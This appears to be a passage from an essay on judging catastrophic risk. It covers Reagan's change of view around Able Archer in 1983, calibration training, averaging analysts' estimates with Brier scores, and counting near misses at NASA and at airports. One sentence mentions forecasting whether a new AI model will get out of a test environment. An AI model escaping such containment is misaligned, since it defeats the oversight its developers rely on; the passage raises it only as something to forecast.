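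On 18 November, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In a speech on 16 January 1984, he called for dialogue and made reducing the risk of war his first priority. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that this was a real change of policy, and that the film, the briefing and Able Archer helped cause it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who often gets the credit for the thaw, came to power more than a year later.

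But Reagan already feared nuclear war before he saw the film. In 1981 he had proposed scrapping all intermediate-range missiles, and in March 1983 he announced a missile defence programme that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The film also did not make him give up any weapons. His diary entry about it also stressed the need for a deterrent, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the film's broadcast on 20 November.

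Reagan's incentives were also changing. He faced an election in 1984, and after three years of military spending he could say he was negotiating from strength. Much of the intelligence about Soviet alarm over Able Archer reached him only in 1984, so it can't explain what he wrote in November 1983. The treaty that removed the intermediate-range missiles came in December 1987, after Gorbachev had made large concessions.

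The change in Reagan's beliefs probably explains his new tone and his wish to reassure Moscow better than it explains the treaty. The most useful part of the change may have been his realization that the Soviets were afraid of him, since he already knew how terrible a nuclear war would be. In terms of the two-player games, this gave him a new reason to think he was in a trust dilemma, where reassurance can work, though success still required a Soviet leader who wanted to cooperate.

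### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Overconfidence is the easiest of these errors to correct. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite the Good Judgment Project's finding that an hour of training markedly reduced it, and Friedman's two-minute version also helped. In Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, Friedman recommends repeated tests with feedback. Most officials as overconfident as those in his survey could see the problem after feedback on as few as 20 claims they had rated 90% likely to be true.

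Nobody can get this kind of feedback on extinction, but an AI company could score its staff's forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a new model will get out of a test environment. A good record would be some reason to trust a person's judgement about larger dangers, though not proof that it is sound.

Asking several people for independent estimates also helps, as long as someone combines them. In 2011, American officials gave President Barack Obama their estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that an analyst can always condense such a range into a single figure.

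One way to combine analysts' estimates is to average them. If three analysts put the probability of a claim at 40%, 60% and 95%, the average is 65%. If the claim is true, the analysts' Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.174, while the 65% estimate scores 0.123. If it is false, the figures are 0.474 and 0.423. The 65% estimate therefore beats the analysts' average score either way. Averaging can't correct an error that all three share, so at least one estimate should come from someone who uses different evidence and gains nothing if the project goes ahead.

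Organisations can also get better at noticing near misses. According to Design World, Madsen found that NASA recorded more near misses and made better use of them when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. NASA was recording few near misses when it launched the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after foam debris hit its wing. The study compared periods in NASA's history, so other changes may explain some of the difference.

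Near misses are worth counting because they reveal differences that disasters are too rare to show. Georgetown University reports figures for four American airports where no aircraft collided on taxiways in the month studied. At New York's Kennedy airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision about 5 times per 100,000 encounters, compared with about 30 times at Memphis. The Memphis figure is based on only five events, but it gives the airport a reason to investigate before a fatal accident.

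For decisions that involve several dangers at once, Elga and his co-authors suggest showing leaders complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. A minister could then pick the plan with the highest chance of survival without doing the multiplication that people got wrong in the allocation task. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials, and the labels would be only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Whoever draws up the list also decides which plans the minister sees, so the list should include at least one plan from outside the department and the option of not going ahead.
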